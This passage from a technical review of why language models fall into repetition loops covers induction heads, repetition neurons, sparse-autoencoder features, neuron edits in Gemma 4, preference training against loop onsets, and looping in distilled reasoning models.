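which means that if only 1% of positions hold a returning token, the old continuation must follow about 89% of the time. Repetition alone was not sufficient. In text where each token was otherwise independent of the one before, even 90% frequency and 90% reliability failed to produce induction heads by the main measure, though other measures picked up some partial copying. Aoyama and colleagues studied whether the heads form, and did not count loops.

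Passages that recur many times over the course of training, as when a web page has many duplicates, have the opposite effect and make models worse at copying. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text plus a small repeated portion, then tested copying on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* pasted 11 times. When repeated data made up 3% of training, at the most harmful number of repeats, models copied only as well as ordinary models up to three times smaller. Their general text prediction suffered less, falling to the level of a model at most 15% smaller. The prefix-matching scores of their induction heads also fell disproportionately.

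Damage peaked at middling numbers of repeats. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a model can't memorise a large body of text it sees only a few times, and needs little capacity to memorise a tiny one, but that in between, memorising takes up capacity needed for general skills such as copying. In the worst-affected two-layer models, extra copies of the paragraph didn't improve prediction at all. Those models had lost the feedback that Xu and colleagues measured with their pasted sentences. So although phrases that recur within a text teach a model to copy, passages that recur across training can damage that ability. Hernandez and colleagues did not check whether the damaged models looped less.

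Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, come closest to tracing the whole path from training text to circuit to loop. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text, but ignored one model's prediction errors wherever a word pair had already appeared in the context, which covered 31.7% of tokens. Early in training, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the altered model 13.3%. A control model trained with the same number of random positions ignored scored 93.5%. By the end of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads had at some point scored above 80% for prefix matching, compared with one in the altered model. In sample continuations, the ordinary model soon began repeating itself, while the altered model repeated itself less.

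That fits the idea that repetition in text builds copying circuits, which then produce loops. However, Şahin and colleagues show the difference in looping only through examples and don't report a loop rate. Their method also rewards the model for avoiding repeats, besides no longer rewarding it for copying, because the correct answer at every position that still counts completes a word pair that is new to the context. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the altered model, six lowered the score of the token they should have copied, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. The altered model may therefore loop less because it learned to avoid repeats, rather than because it lacks induction heads.

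### A census of fixed points

All these experiments used one or two model designs at a time, so they reveal little about how much the design matters. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models on a common test:

1. Draw two tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
2. Give the model only those two tokens and take its most probable next token.
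3. Drop the older of the two, add the new one, and repeat.
4. Check whether the run settles on a token that the model keeps following with itself, called a fixed point.

The rule for each step is

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x\, p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Vera Zúñiga ran this from 96 random starts per model and recorded the fraction that ended at a fixed point. In eight of the 17 models, at least 30% of runs ended at fixed points, and those runs were concentrated on one main endpoint. Each model fell into the same class with a second set of random starts.

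The most informative comparison is between models of similar size, all trained on The Pile, a large public text collection. Pythia and GPT-Neo are transformers, while RWKV, like Mamba, carries a running state.

| Model | Runs ending at a fixed point | Runs ending at the model's commonest endpoint | That endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-160m | 0.432 | 0.432 | newline |
| gpt-neo-125m | 0.052 | 0.464 | "side" |
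| rwkv-4-169m | 0.000 | 0.474 | newline |
| mamba-130m | 0.000 | 0.573 | "The" |

Models of nearly the same size, trained on the same text, gave very different results. The difference persisted across Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters and GPT-Neo models up to 2.7 billion. GPT-Neo is a transformer but behaved like RWKV and Mamba, which aren't, so whether a model is a transformer doesn't explain the difference.

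Vera Zúñiga interprets the results to mean that models reach the same endpoints but differ in whether they stay there. Six of the seven models in those two families ended most often at the newline. The largest GPT-Neo model reached it in 59% of runs, more often than pythia-160m did, but only 3.6% of its runs reached a fixed point. The exception among the seven was gpt-neo-125m, the closest match for pythia-160m, and the table shows other endpoints too, so the evidence that models share endpoints is weaker than the evidence that they differ in staying there.

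In the census, the most common endpoint ranked in the top tenth of tokens by inflow in 12 of the 13 models with usable data. But when Vera Zúñiga compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, only one of the 13 still stood out for its inflow. The runs were moving toward frequent tokens, which is hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' emphasis on inflow over frequency.

A test of whether loops come from the training data was inconclusive. One version of Pythia was trained on a copy of The Pile with most duplicates removed, and its fixed-point fraction was 0.427, compared with 0.458 for the ordinary version of the same size. But the deduplicated copy was smaller, so the model went through much of it twice. Removing duplicate documents also leaves the repetition within each document, which is the kind that builds induction heads.

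Every run in this census must eventually return to an earlier pair of tokens and then cycle forever, because there are finitely many pairs and the rule involves no chance. A low fixed-point fraction therefore doesn't mean that a model resists loops. The fraction counts only cycles of a single token, whereas Pythia's natural loops were usually much longer. Vera Zúñiga has not established how the fraction relates to repetition in ordinary output.

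The test conditions are artificial as well. In a companion paper, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), Vera Zúñiga let six models see more of the preceding tokens. With a window of 16, four had no fixed points. Putting a nine-token fragment of a table of contents before the two-token window moved one Pythia model from 0.427 to 0.016, but moved Falcon3-1B-Base, another small model, from 0.214 to 0.979. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) describes an earlier case of this problem, in which Vera Zúñiga measured a sharp transition to three decimal places and then concluded that it came from the testing procedure and not from any language model.

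Because the census used the same procedure for every model, the differences between models are real, but they apply only to two-token fragments with no preceding text. Pythia is the only family trained on The Pile that showed the pattern. Models from six other families also showed it, but they were trained on other text, so the difference between Pythia and the other families trained on The Pile may reflect something peculiar to Pythia.

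### What each kind of evidence can settle

Training experiments can show that a change in training causes a change in looping. Li and colleagues did this convincingly for GPT-2, but they kept the model's design constant, so they could not measure how much it contributes. Comparing finished models can show that training text and model size don't determine looping on their own. It can't identify the other causes, because models from different families also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and the order in which they saw the data. In reasoning models, loops may also come from imperfect learning from a larger model's answers.

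Only switching off a finished model's copying circuits can establish that it needs them to loop, so neither kind of evidence is enough. A fuller test would train several model families on text with different amounts of repetition, count loops in their ordinary output, then ablate the induction heads and count them again. If more repetitive text led to more loops only while those heads were active, the data and network accounts would describe two stages of one process. If the difference survived the ablation, the text would also have to produce loops by some other route.

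## Tracing loops to attention heads and single neurons

Researchers have looked for the parts of a trained model that cause loops by switching off or altering attention heads, MLP neurons, and activity patterns spread across many neurons while the model generates text.

### Neurons that become active once text repeats

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that are more active inside a loop than just before it. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model. A text qualified if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They took the onset to be the point where the sequence starts for the second time, and scored each neuron $n$ by

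$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_n^{\text{before}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_n^{\text{after}}$ is the neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens starting at the onset, and $\bar{a}_n^{\text{before}}$ is its average over the 30 tokens before it. Hiraoka and Inui call the neurons with the highest scores repetition neurons.

Only a few of Gemma-2B's 294,912 neurons had very high scores, and the top four became more active as the loop went on. In all four models, the last layer held the most repetition neurons, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect the repetition and the last-layer neurons produce the copy.

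A neuron can respond to a loop without helping to sustain it, so they also ran an ablation, setting the repetition neurons to zero from the onset of repetition in 100 new looping texts per model. This removed the repetition from up to 25% of the texts, or 35% with the best settings, while switching off random neurons removed less. The text stayed grammatical, and perplexity barely changed. This is causal evidence that the neurons contribute to looping, but most of the loops continued without them.

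Hiraoka and Inui then boosted the repetition neurons instead of switching them off. In 100 healthy texts per model, they added 1.0 to the activation of each chosen neuron from the 51st token on. The more neurons they boosted, the more texts looped. In a passage about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its sentence, then began copying sentences from before the intervention, which suggests that these neurons promote copying from the context in general. Boosting random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer. Disturbing the hidden states may therefore be enough to start a loop, so boosting the repetition neurons is weaker evidence of their role than switching them off.

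If induction heads drive repetition neurons, we might expect to find the two in nearby layers. In Gemma-2B they share two peaks, although induction heads are most common in layer 14 and repetition neurons in layer 18, the last layer. Hiraoka and Inui found no strong alignment in Pythia and LLaMA. Some of the earlier neuron peaks coincided with heads that attend to the previous copy of the current token rather than to the token after it. Such heads can detect that a token has occurred before, but they don't retrieve what followed it. Induction heads could still drive repetition neurons in much later layers, because a head's output stays in the residual stream, where any later layer can read it. Testing for this connection requires switching off both the heads and the neurons.

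### What a model loses with its copying circuits

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested how ablations in Llama 3.1 8B affect repetition and in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They switched off either 250 repetition neurons from one part of the network or the 31 of the model's 1,024 attention heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. To test in-context learning, they used prompts with ten labelled sequences and one to classify. A patterned sequence such as "XHXH" had the label "Foo", and an unpatterned one such as "ZEWF" had the label "Bar". To test repetition, they applied the same ablations to 100 texts that would otherwise loop, starting at the onset of the repetition.

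| Component switched off | Change in patterned sequences labelled correctly (percentage points, range over five tasks) | Effect on loops |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition neurons, first fifth of layers | −2 to +1 | Negligible |
| Repetition neurons, middle fifth | −7 to −2 | Fewer |
| Repetition neurons, last fifth | −68 to −38 | Up to 40% fewer |
| 31 induction heads | −77 to −53 | Sharply fewer |

The losses in the last two rows look worse than they are, because the ablated models had partly shifted towards answering "Bar", which made them better at labelling unpatterned sequences. On the task with sequences like "XHXH", switching off the induction heads lowered accuracy by 77 points on patterned sequences and raised it by 15 on unpatterned ones. Half the sequences were of each kind, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points. Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism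 for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports a similar figure, a largest drop of about 32%, after ablating a few induction heads in two other models. Those models ended up close to random guessing.

Doan and colleagues recommend switching off only the middle-layer neurons, which reduces loops with little harm to performance. In translation into English, this lowered the BLEU score, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, by less than a point. Switching off the late-layer neurons lowered it by about 4 to 12 points. So a model can loop less and still keep most of its ability to use context, even though looping and using context share components.

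When Doan and colleagues switched off the induction heads and the late neurons together, correct labelling of patterned sequences fell by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. They propose a cascade in which induction heads detect a pattern and activate the neurons, which then enforce the repetition. However, in a simple chain, switching off either part would break the whole process, so switching off both should do no more damage than switching off one. The extra damage suggests that the neurons also receive input from elsewhere, perhaps from heads outside the 31.

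The results for loops are also less specific than they appear in the table. Switching off random heads reduced loops somewhat too. Switching off more than 3% of the heads, again in order of prefix-matching score, brought some loops back. Doan and colleagues conclude that many heads contribute to repetition and that it is hard to pick out only those responsible.

### Whether induction heads crowd out the others

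A stronger claim is that a loop begins to sustain itself when induction heads outweigh everything else in the network. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, split the logits at each step into the part that comes from induction heads, $l_{\text{ind}}$, and the part that comes from other heads, $l_{\text{other}}$. Their measure of dominance, which they call toxicity, is

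$$\tau = \frac{\lVert l_{\text{ind}} \rVert}{\lVert l_{\text{ind}} \rVert + \lVert l_{\text{other}} \rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the length of each vector. The value is 0.5 when the two parts are equally large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older Qwen model, $\tau$ rose sharply when the task was to repeat something 512 times and stayed fairly low on ordinary exam questions. Entropy fell more than five times as fast when $\tau$ was 0.65 or more as when it was below 0.5.

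To fix this, Wang and colleagues divide the output of every induction head by $\log(t+2)$, where $t$ is the number of the generation step. This reduces the output to about 91% of its normal strength at step 1, 22% at step 100 and 16% at step 500. Perplexity rose only from 2.21 to 2.25. But the reduction depends on the length of the response rather than on $\tau$, so it weakens copying just as much in a long answer that isn't looping. If a model had to copy a surname from the prompt 500 tokens into its answer, these heads would provide only about a sixth of their usual signal.

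The evidence that the repair works is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues write that the repaired model followed requested repetition counts of up to 512, but for the 512-repeat task they report a score of 118.9 for this method and 186.7 for a linear version that they rank as worse. Shuxun Wang, the first author, withdrew the paper in December 2025 with the comment "Need to be refined". A March 2026 survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, still cites it as an account of why models loop.

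Even if the measurements are right, a high $\tau$ in repetitive text shows only that the two occur together. The task also required repetition, and Mahaut and Franzon found that many heads each contribute a little to natural loops. The dominance account may therefore describe prompted copying better than loops in ordinary text.

### Features in place of neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to separate the unrelated concepts a single neuron may respond to. It rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of fixed directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time:

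$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while penalising the number or size of active features. Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept. Researchers can strengthen a feature by adding more of its direction to the hidden state, or weaken it by subtracting some.

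In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used existing sparse autoencoders for three models to look for features that cause repetition. They gave the models prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer contributed to predicting "Jack" rather than "Jackson". The middle and final layers contributed most. In those layers, they strengthened one feature at a time, had the model answer questions, and gave each answer a repeat score between 0 and 1 based on how often its words recurred. They classed a feature as a repetition feature if its answers scored at least 0.4.

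The table gives the scores for questions that ask for lists, where repetition was worst.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Ordinary features strengthened | Repetition features strengthened | Repetition features weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

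The jump in the fourth column partly reflects how Yao and colleagues selected these features, which they chose for raising the repeat score. The last column is a better test. Weakening the features clearly helped GPT-2 small and Llama on lists but changed little on academic and everyday questions, where the models repeated themselves less to begin with. Ordinary top-k sampling, which draws only from the *k* most probable tokens, did about as well on lists, where Gemma scored 0.14 with it and 0.13 with the features weakened.

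It is also unclear whether these are features for repetition. Those found with more than one set of questions concerned names, time and mathematics. Strengthening any topic feature enough will make a text keep returning to that topic. When Yao and colleagues strengthened an ordinary feature for political campaigns, the output kept mentioning presidents. Some repetition features may be topic features that push the word count over the threshold sooner.

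### Editing the weights of Gemma 4

All these interventions require special code while the model is running. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI instead permanently edited the weights of Gemma 4, a family of open models that Google released in 2026. They judged each edit by whether complete responses still looped.

Gemma 4 models loop when asked for long factual lists. The researchers used eight prompts, including requests for the 88 constellations, the 151 original Pokémon, and the episodes of the television series *Firefly* and *The Wire*. Short lists such as the noble gases served as controls. They ran each prompt eight times with thinking (written reasoning before the answer) and eight times without, which gave 128 responses per model. They used a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 1,536 tokens per response.

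Different models tended to loop on different prompts. E2B, the smallest, looped on the constellations in seven of eight runs with thinking turned off. In one of these soft loops, it named 47 constellations mostly correctly and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. The largest model, 31B, also fell into tight loops, once repeating a short phrase about a *Wire* episode until it ran out of tokens. An automatic detector flagged a tight loop when a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens appeared at least three times in a row at the end of a response, and a soft loop when at least four consecutive lines had the same content. In an audit, human reviewers judged about 88% of the flagged responses to be repetitive, and the detector caught 82% of the responses they judged repetitive.

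#### Choosing which neurons to edit

The researchers first recorded one looping response per model, then switched off one layer's attention or MLP at a time. At one point in its loop, E2B gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997 as the next token. Switching off the MLP in layer 13 lowered that probability to 0.017, and switching off the attention in layer 14 or the MLP in layer 15 lowered it almost to zero. Switching off either component in any other layer had no meaningful effect.

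Within a candidate layer, they gave every neuron an attribution score:

$$\Delta_n = -\sum_{p} a_n(p)\, \frac{\partial \log P(t \mid x_{\le p})}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

The activation of neuron $n$ at position $p$ is $a_n(p)$, and $t$ is the token that continues the loop. The derivative measures how much the log-probability of $t$ would change if the neuron became slightly more active. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.1 at one position, setting it to zero should lower the log-probability there by about 0.2, so that position adds −0.2 to the score. Neurons with negative scores promote the loop, and those with positive scores suppress it. This approximation ranks every neuron in a layer in one pass, whereas switching them off individually would take thousands of passes.

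The scores only produced candidates, so Lazaridis and colleagues tried edits of different sizes and kept the smallest that stopped most loops without hurting performance on general tests. An edit could set a neuron's output to zero, amplify it, or reverse its sign so that it pushed away from the loop instead of towards it.

In E2B, edits worked best in layer 10, not in layers 13 to 15, where the word "Scor" appears. In layer 15, zeroing the neurons that favoured the loop was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled on another constellation. Zeroing neuron 3513 in layer 10 changed the probability of "Scor" at the loop position by less than 0.0001. The researchers' explanation is that this neuron has a tiny effect at each of several hundred tokens, which gradually steers the response into the loop. A test at a single position misses this cumulative effect. Zeroing the three neurons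 in layer 10 that most favoured the loop still left 4 of the 13 loops, apparently because other neurons could have the same effect. Reversing the sign of neuron 3513 alone removed all 13.

The edit for 31B was far larger. The researchers zeroed 1,062 neurons in layer 36, combining the top 1,000 for a *Firefly* loop with the top 100 for a *Wire* loop. Zeroing only neurons that ranked highly for both prompts barely helped, leaving 9 to 11 of 13 loops.

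The 26B model is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers has 128 small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers disabled three of the model's 3,840 experts. In a recorded output, each of these three had received under 6% of tokens before the loop and over 60% during it.

#### Results on new runs

The researchers had chosen the edits by their effect on the original runs, so success on those runs proves little. They therefore tested the same edits, unchanged, with new random seeds on six new prompts. Four were rewordings of prompts that had caused loops, and the other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements.

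| Model | Edit | Loops in the runs used to choose the edit (of 128) | Loops in new runs (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed, 1 amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons zeroed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts disabled | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

With the two-neuron version for E2B, loops across the four models fell from 46 to 12 in 384 new runs, and general test scores did not drop detectably. The single-neuron edit did much worse than expected from its first result. It prevented five of the six loops but caused three new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of responses that ended on their own also fell, from 90 of 96 to 81. The two-neuron version prevented more loops but had a similar drawback. On lists with a known set of answers, E2B's coverage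 fell from about 80% to 70%.

The strongest result is for E4B, where zeroing three of 430,080 neurons removed 16 of 18 loops and left the lists as complete as before. This comes close to a repair on the scale from the first section, but it is uncertain how widely the edit works. All 46 loops occurred on the four reworded prompts, and the two new lists caused none before or after the edits. When Lazaridis and colleagues accounted for the small number of prompts, the range of plausible effects for each model included zero.

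### Why the edits do not reveal a single loop circuit

To test whether the edited neurons form a loop circuit, the researchers made five random edits per model, each to the same number of neurons or experts in the same layers as the chosen edit. For E4B, and for 31B with thinking, the chosen edit left fewer loops than any of the five. In E4B with thinking, an average of 13% of responses still looped after a random edit, compared with 4% after the chosen one. In the 26B model, random edits did about as well as the chosen one. With thinking, disabling three random experts reduced loops from 5 in 48 runs to an average of 2.4, and disabling the chosen experts reduced them to 2. In that model, almost any small disturbance may keep some responses from looping.

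The attribution rankings were also unstable. Lazaridis and colleagues recorded six loops from each of E4B and 31B and ranked the neurons separately for every loop. The rankings would agree if the same neurons were responsible every time. Even for two loops from the same prompt, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the top 100 neurons overlapped by 10% and 20%. The layer whose removal most weakened the loop was never the layer the researchers had edited.

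Studies also differ on which layers are involved. Hiraoka and Inui found the most repetition neurons in the last layer, while the Gemma 4 edits lie between about 29% and 73% of the way through the network. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) traces the first signs of repetition to the four earliest layers of several models. Damping the whole attention output in those layers worked better than damping individual heads. However, that study examined loops that attackers had triggered deliberately, which may arise differently from other loops. The methods also measure different things, and a neuron's activity, its effect on the next token and its effect on a whole response can peak in different layers.

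These results suggest that a loop is a state that many components can support, and which combination does so depends on the model and the text. Self-reinforcement would help explain this, because once the context contains several copies of a passage, any component sensitive to repetition can respond to them. A small edit can still prevent the loop if it acts earlier and steers the response away from the first repeats. By contrast, *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) links attention sinks to models' failure to repeat a single word on request, and a patch aimed at that mechanism changes the behaviour.

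### What replaces the loop when a fact is missing

Lazaridis and colleagues found another problem when they raised the 1,536-token limit to 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and ran the three hardest prompts with thinking. The two smaller models still finished nearly all their responses, but the larger ones often fell into what the researchers call doom looping, in which the model keeps correcting itself without settling on an answer. In one run, 31B generated thousands of tokens about the title of a single *Wire* episode, wrote that it was looping and would just list the titles correctly, and then started again. Some of these runs end in verbatim loops, while others keep producing new wording.

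| Model (48 long runs each) | Ended in a tight or soft loop | Still correcting itself at the limit | Finished on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, unedited | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, unedited | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits cut the number of detected loops by about half, but fewer responses finished, so counting only loops would miss the increase in failures. Fewer responses may have finished partly because the edit to 31B disrupted a useful behavior. When the unedited model listed the constellations, it often checked the alphabet at the end, noted that there were none under W, X, Y or Z, and then stopped. With a 4,000-token limit, it completed the list in five of eight runs. After the edit, the check usually disappeared, and only one of eight runs succeeded.

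The researchers think the underlying problem is missing knowledge, since preventing repetition can't supply an episode title the model doesn't have. That fits Ivgi and colleagues' idea that repetition is a fallback for a model that is uncertain how to continue. Endless self-correction would then be another such fallback. But the experiment doesn't establish that missing knowledge is the cause, because it didn't compare facts the models had learned with facts they hadn't. An attempt to target the self-correction directly also failed. Disabling the experts active during self-correction in 26B removed late tight loops, but made the model loop on the Pokémon list in five of eight runs, where it had never looped before. The same experts seem to be needed for ordinary checking.

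### Training against the first token of a loop

An alternative is to train the model to avoid entering a loop, without locating any component. Final Token Preference Optimization, or FTPO, began as a way to suppress overused phrases, and the company Liquid AI adapted it to loops in a recipe called Antidoom. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes the procedure:

1. Let the model write, and collect the responses that loop.
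2. Find the token at which each loop begins, and mark it as the rejected choice.
3. Mark other tokens that the model itself considered plausible at that position as the preferred choices.
4. Train a small set of added weights to favour the preferred tokens, with a penalty that keeps the other logits close to their original values.

The Jais developers applied this to six models, ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues had earlier trained a model to lower the probability of each further repeat. FTPO instead acts at the onset of repetition, before self-reinforcement has built up.

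Lazaridis and colleagues compared FTPO with their own approach on Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 prompts that neither method had used. The original model looped on 181 of them, according to Antidoom's detector. Their approach, which reversed the sign of 100 neurons in layer 12, reduced that to 104, removing 111 loops but introducing 34 new ones. Training with FTPO on examples drawn from 20,000 generated pairs reduced it to zero, and scores on general tests stayed about the same or rose.

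That result depended on stopping the training early. When the researchers trained the model on all the examples once, 26 loops remained and its other abilities collapsed. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 88% to 15%. The method also needs enough loops to learn from. For Gemma's E4B, the same procedure yielded only 2,080 pairs, and the trained model looped in 18 of 96 new runs, as often as before. Zeroing three neurons had reduced that number to 2.

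FTPO's perfect score on Qwen also overstates how many responses it fixed. Of the 181 responses that looped before FTPO, only 68 ended on their own after it. The detector found no loops in the other 113, but they still ran to the token limit.

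## Reasoning models that circle without reaching an answer

A model can go over the same reasoning until it reaches its token limit without repeating any text exactly. This happens mostly in reasoning models, which learn from long chains of working that include useful backward steps, such as restating the problem, checking a result, or dropping an approach and starting again. Any of these steps can lead the model to repeat work it has already done, and a chain of 30,000 tokens has room for hundreds of them, far more than a short reply.

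In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, first posted in December 2025, Pipis, Garg and colleagues found that reasoning models in the Qwen and Phi-4 families looped much more on competition mathematics than their instruction-tuned counterparts. *Jais 3* links the problem to fine-tuning on example conversations in which reasoning made up about half of the model's side. After this stage of training, the Jais models had an average loop rate of 13.8%.

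### From circling to exact repetition

One puzzle in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, pairs the letters A to L at random, sorts each pair into a two-letter word, and lists the six words alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. Under greedy decoding OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, began well by counting the possible pairings. Its trace then went roughly like this:

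1. Each pair becomes a word with its letters in alphabetical order.
2. Whichever letter came first in the pair, the earlier one in the alphabet starts the word.
3. So every word is just the pair, sorted.
4. "so the word is the two letters in order", repeated with small variations until the model settled into a verbatim loop.

The first three lines are a semantic loop because they state the same fact in different words. All three are true, but the model never derives the useful conclusion that no pair can have both its letters after G. The runs in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* that were still producing corrections at the token limit are also semantic loops, though they never reached exact repetition.

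OpenThinker3-1.5B is a distilled model, or student, trained on answers written by a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues cut the student's reasoning trace where the final loop began and had the teacher continue it greedily. All five of the teacher's attempts avoided the loop and made progress, though some miscounted at the end. All five of the student's own attempts looped. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of 50 teacher continuations contained a key insight, compared with 1 of 50 from the student. The text before the cut could therefore be continued without looping, but the student gave the useful steps too little probability.

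### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. They drew 20 responses to each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025 at each of six temperatures. The table shows some of the loop rates under greedy decoding.

| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B (student of QwQ-32B) | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B (student of QwQ-32B) | 10% |
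| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |

The criterion is strict. When the researchers instead counted any 10-token sequence that occurred 10 times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the model kept using. The strict criterion misses responses that circle in new words until the limit, so these rates cover only verbatim looping.

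A student model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the students' extra looping to errors in learning. Difficulty also matters. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, looping more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept announcing that they would now write it in plain text, which a hard step in the mathematics can't explain.

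Models released in 2026 still loop unless their developers train them not to. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) reports how often a small model looped after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples barely changed the rate, from 15.7% to 15.0%. Training the model to prefer other answers over looping ones reduced it to 4.3%, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated sequences reduced it to 0.4%. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) reports on the method that trains against the first token of a loop.

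| Model | Loop rate before the fix | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 3, average | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 15.7% | 0.4% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B, early version | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, greedy decoding | 22.9% | 1.0% |

These rates aren't comparable with one another or with the AIME figures, because the prompts and detectors differ. In its training pipeline, for example, Liquid AI counts a passage as a loop once it has repeated four times over at least 60 characters. None of these sources tested the leading closed models of 2026.

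### An easy step back and a hard step forward

It is hard to show how a learning error becomes a loop in a real model, because nobody can list all the steps the model might take next. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on an artificial task in which they knew every possible next step.

The task uses a star graph. A start node leads to a root, and five paths fan out from the root to five endpoints, one of which is the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of connections between randomly labelled nodes and writes a walk from the start to the goal. In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. These jumps represent the backward steps in a chain of reasoning.

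Most of this is easy to learn, because jumping back only requires copying the start node, and every node except the root has only one way forward. At the root, the model must work out which of five branches leads to the goal, and earlier research found that transformers trained to predict the next token fail to learn this.

Pipis and colleagues prove what the best possible learner does if it can't tell the branches apart. Let $p$ be the probability of the easy step in training and $n$ the number of branches. Training rewards the learner for matching how often each step is correct. Since it can't use the context, it can only match the averages over all graphs:

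$$P(\text{jump back}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each branch}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the jump back has probability 0.3, and the 0.7 for moving forward is split evenly among five branches, giving each 0.14. Moving forward is more likely overall, but greedy decoding picks the most likely single option, which is the jump back. The model then moves from the start to the root and faces the same choice again, so it loops. Three branches are enough to cause the loop, because each gets about 0.23. With two, each would get 0.35, and greedy decoding would move forward.

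This argument assumes that the learner uses only its current position. A transformer also has access to the walk so far, so it could in principle detect that it keeps returning. The trained model, with about 85 million parameters, still mostly failed to escape. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, whereas picking one branch at random would succeed in 20%.

With shorter paths, the same model learned to pick the right branch, and the loops disappeared. They came back when the researchers trained smaller networks on the shorter paths. Greedy walks returned from the root to the start about 10 times on average in a two-layer network and 53 times in a one-layer network, but never in the full-size one. This is good causal evidence that loops in small networks can result from either a harder task or too little capacity. For real models, the evidence is mainly the pattern of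 loop rates and a few traces.

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The researchers retrained the small models after a reader found an error in how they handled padding (filler tokens that even out the length of training examples). The main conclusions still held, but some numbers in older summaries will differ.

### Why a higher temperature only hides the error

Raising the temperature makes the model less likely to jump back, but it can't help the model identify the right branch. The table shows the probabilities above at different temperatures.

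| Temperature | Jump back | Right branch | Four wrong branches together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 62% |

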